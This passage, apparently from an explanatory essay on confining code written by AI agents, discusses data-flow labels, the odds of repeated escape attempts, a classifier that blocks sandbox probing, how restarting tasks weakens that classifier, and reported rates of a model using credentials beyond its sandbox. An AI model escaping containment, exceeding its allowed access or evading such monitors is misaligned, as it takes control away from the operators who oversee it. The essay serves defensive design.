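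The operator could also have trusted code fetch the rates first and then run the agent's program with no network access. This works because the rates don't depend on anything private. But if the company wanted an outside service to translate the spreadsheet, it would have to send that service some of the contents.

Data-flow tracking is more general. The runtime labels each value as public or private, and labels a result private if any value used to compute it was private. `get_rate` accepts only public values, so it rejects the salaries however the program has rearranged them. But the currency codes came from the same spreadsheet and are private too, so this rule would also block the program that the company wanted. Trusted code has to check each currency code against a public list and relabel it as public, and whoever writes that step has to decide what data may leave. The runtime must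 also track when private values affect which steps the program runs. If a program makes a request only when a salary is above some amount, the request reveals something about the salary even if its text contains no private data.

A model could be asked to prove that its program obeys this rule. Java's verifier could not have checked it, because Java's types describe what kind of value something is but not where it came from.

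If a person had to approve each outgoing message, they would probably notice a list of salaries where a currency code should be, as long as requests were rare enough for people to keep reading them. A log could only help the company find out afterwards what had been sent.

### An author who can look for flaws

Some of an agent's programs may come from a model that is very good at finding bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Finding a published flaw may be easier than finding a new one, but an unnamed security firm also reported results from live searches. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found for the firm had been missed by every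 other frontier model the firm had tried.

Defenders can use the same skill. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that each round of work with Claude models in 2026 left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so defenders can fix every flaw that one model is able to find and still leave some that the next can find. This fits what happened to Wasmtime, whose maintainers fixed eleven flaws after a search with language models in April and then had to fix more critical ones in the autumn.

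A model can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability p of escaping, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to get past the boundary has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. This is a simplification, because a model may learn from its failures, and because no number of attempts will succeed if the boundary has no flaw the model can find.

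Unlike the browsers of 1996, which kept no record of what applets did, an agent's operator can watch for failed attempts. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose that each attempt either escapes, with probability p, or gets caught, with probability q, or fails unnoticed so that the model can try again. The chance that the model escapes before it is caught is

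p / (p + q).

If p is still one in a thousand and the classifier catches half of all attempts, that chance is about 0.2%, however many attempts the model would have made. The benefit disappears if someone can restart the task after each alert.

A more skilled model isn't necessarily more likely to try to escape. In tests that used a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec. But an operator can't rely on a model's tendencies alone, because a prompt injection or a hostile customer may direct it.

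### A language boundary or a hardware one?

Developers disagree about whether a language-level boundary is enough for the small programs that agents write. Agrawal accepts one for functions that need only a few selected services. He says such functions may have to respond in under a millisecond, which rules out starting a container each time, but he reports no measurements. A program that doesn't need a shell, a file system or a package manager is also easier to confine without the Linux system that includes them. The spreadsheet example also supports using a language-level boundary, since a narrower function would have stopped the leak and a stronger boundary would not have.

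Docker argues for a hardware boundary once an agent can install packages and reach the network. A language runtime can confine only programs in the forms it supports, and packages often include machine code. Docker also says that a hardware boundary is hard to add later, which matters if users start by asking an agent for small functions and gradually ask it to do more. Docker acknowledges that this isolation has a downside. It has an obvious interest in selling the isolation, but others without that interest have reached similar conclusions. Java's maintainers recommend containers or virtual machines over a sandbox inside the JVM. The Google engineers who studied Spectre concluded that code could read any memory in its own address space.

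The two sides are partly discussing different programs, since Agrawal also moves to a container when an agent has to install packages. Their real disagreement is about small functions, where the answer depends on what an attacker would gain by escaping the language runtime. Willison (2026) describes running an agent's code in a dedicated sandbox while the agent itself stays outside. If the process running the code contains only one user's spreadsheet, which the code can already read, and the operating system gives that process no other access, an attacker gains very little by escaping. If the same process holds a thousand customers' data, a single compiler mistake could expose all of it. Cloudflare faces this risk and doesn't rely on the language runtime alone for isolation.
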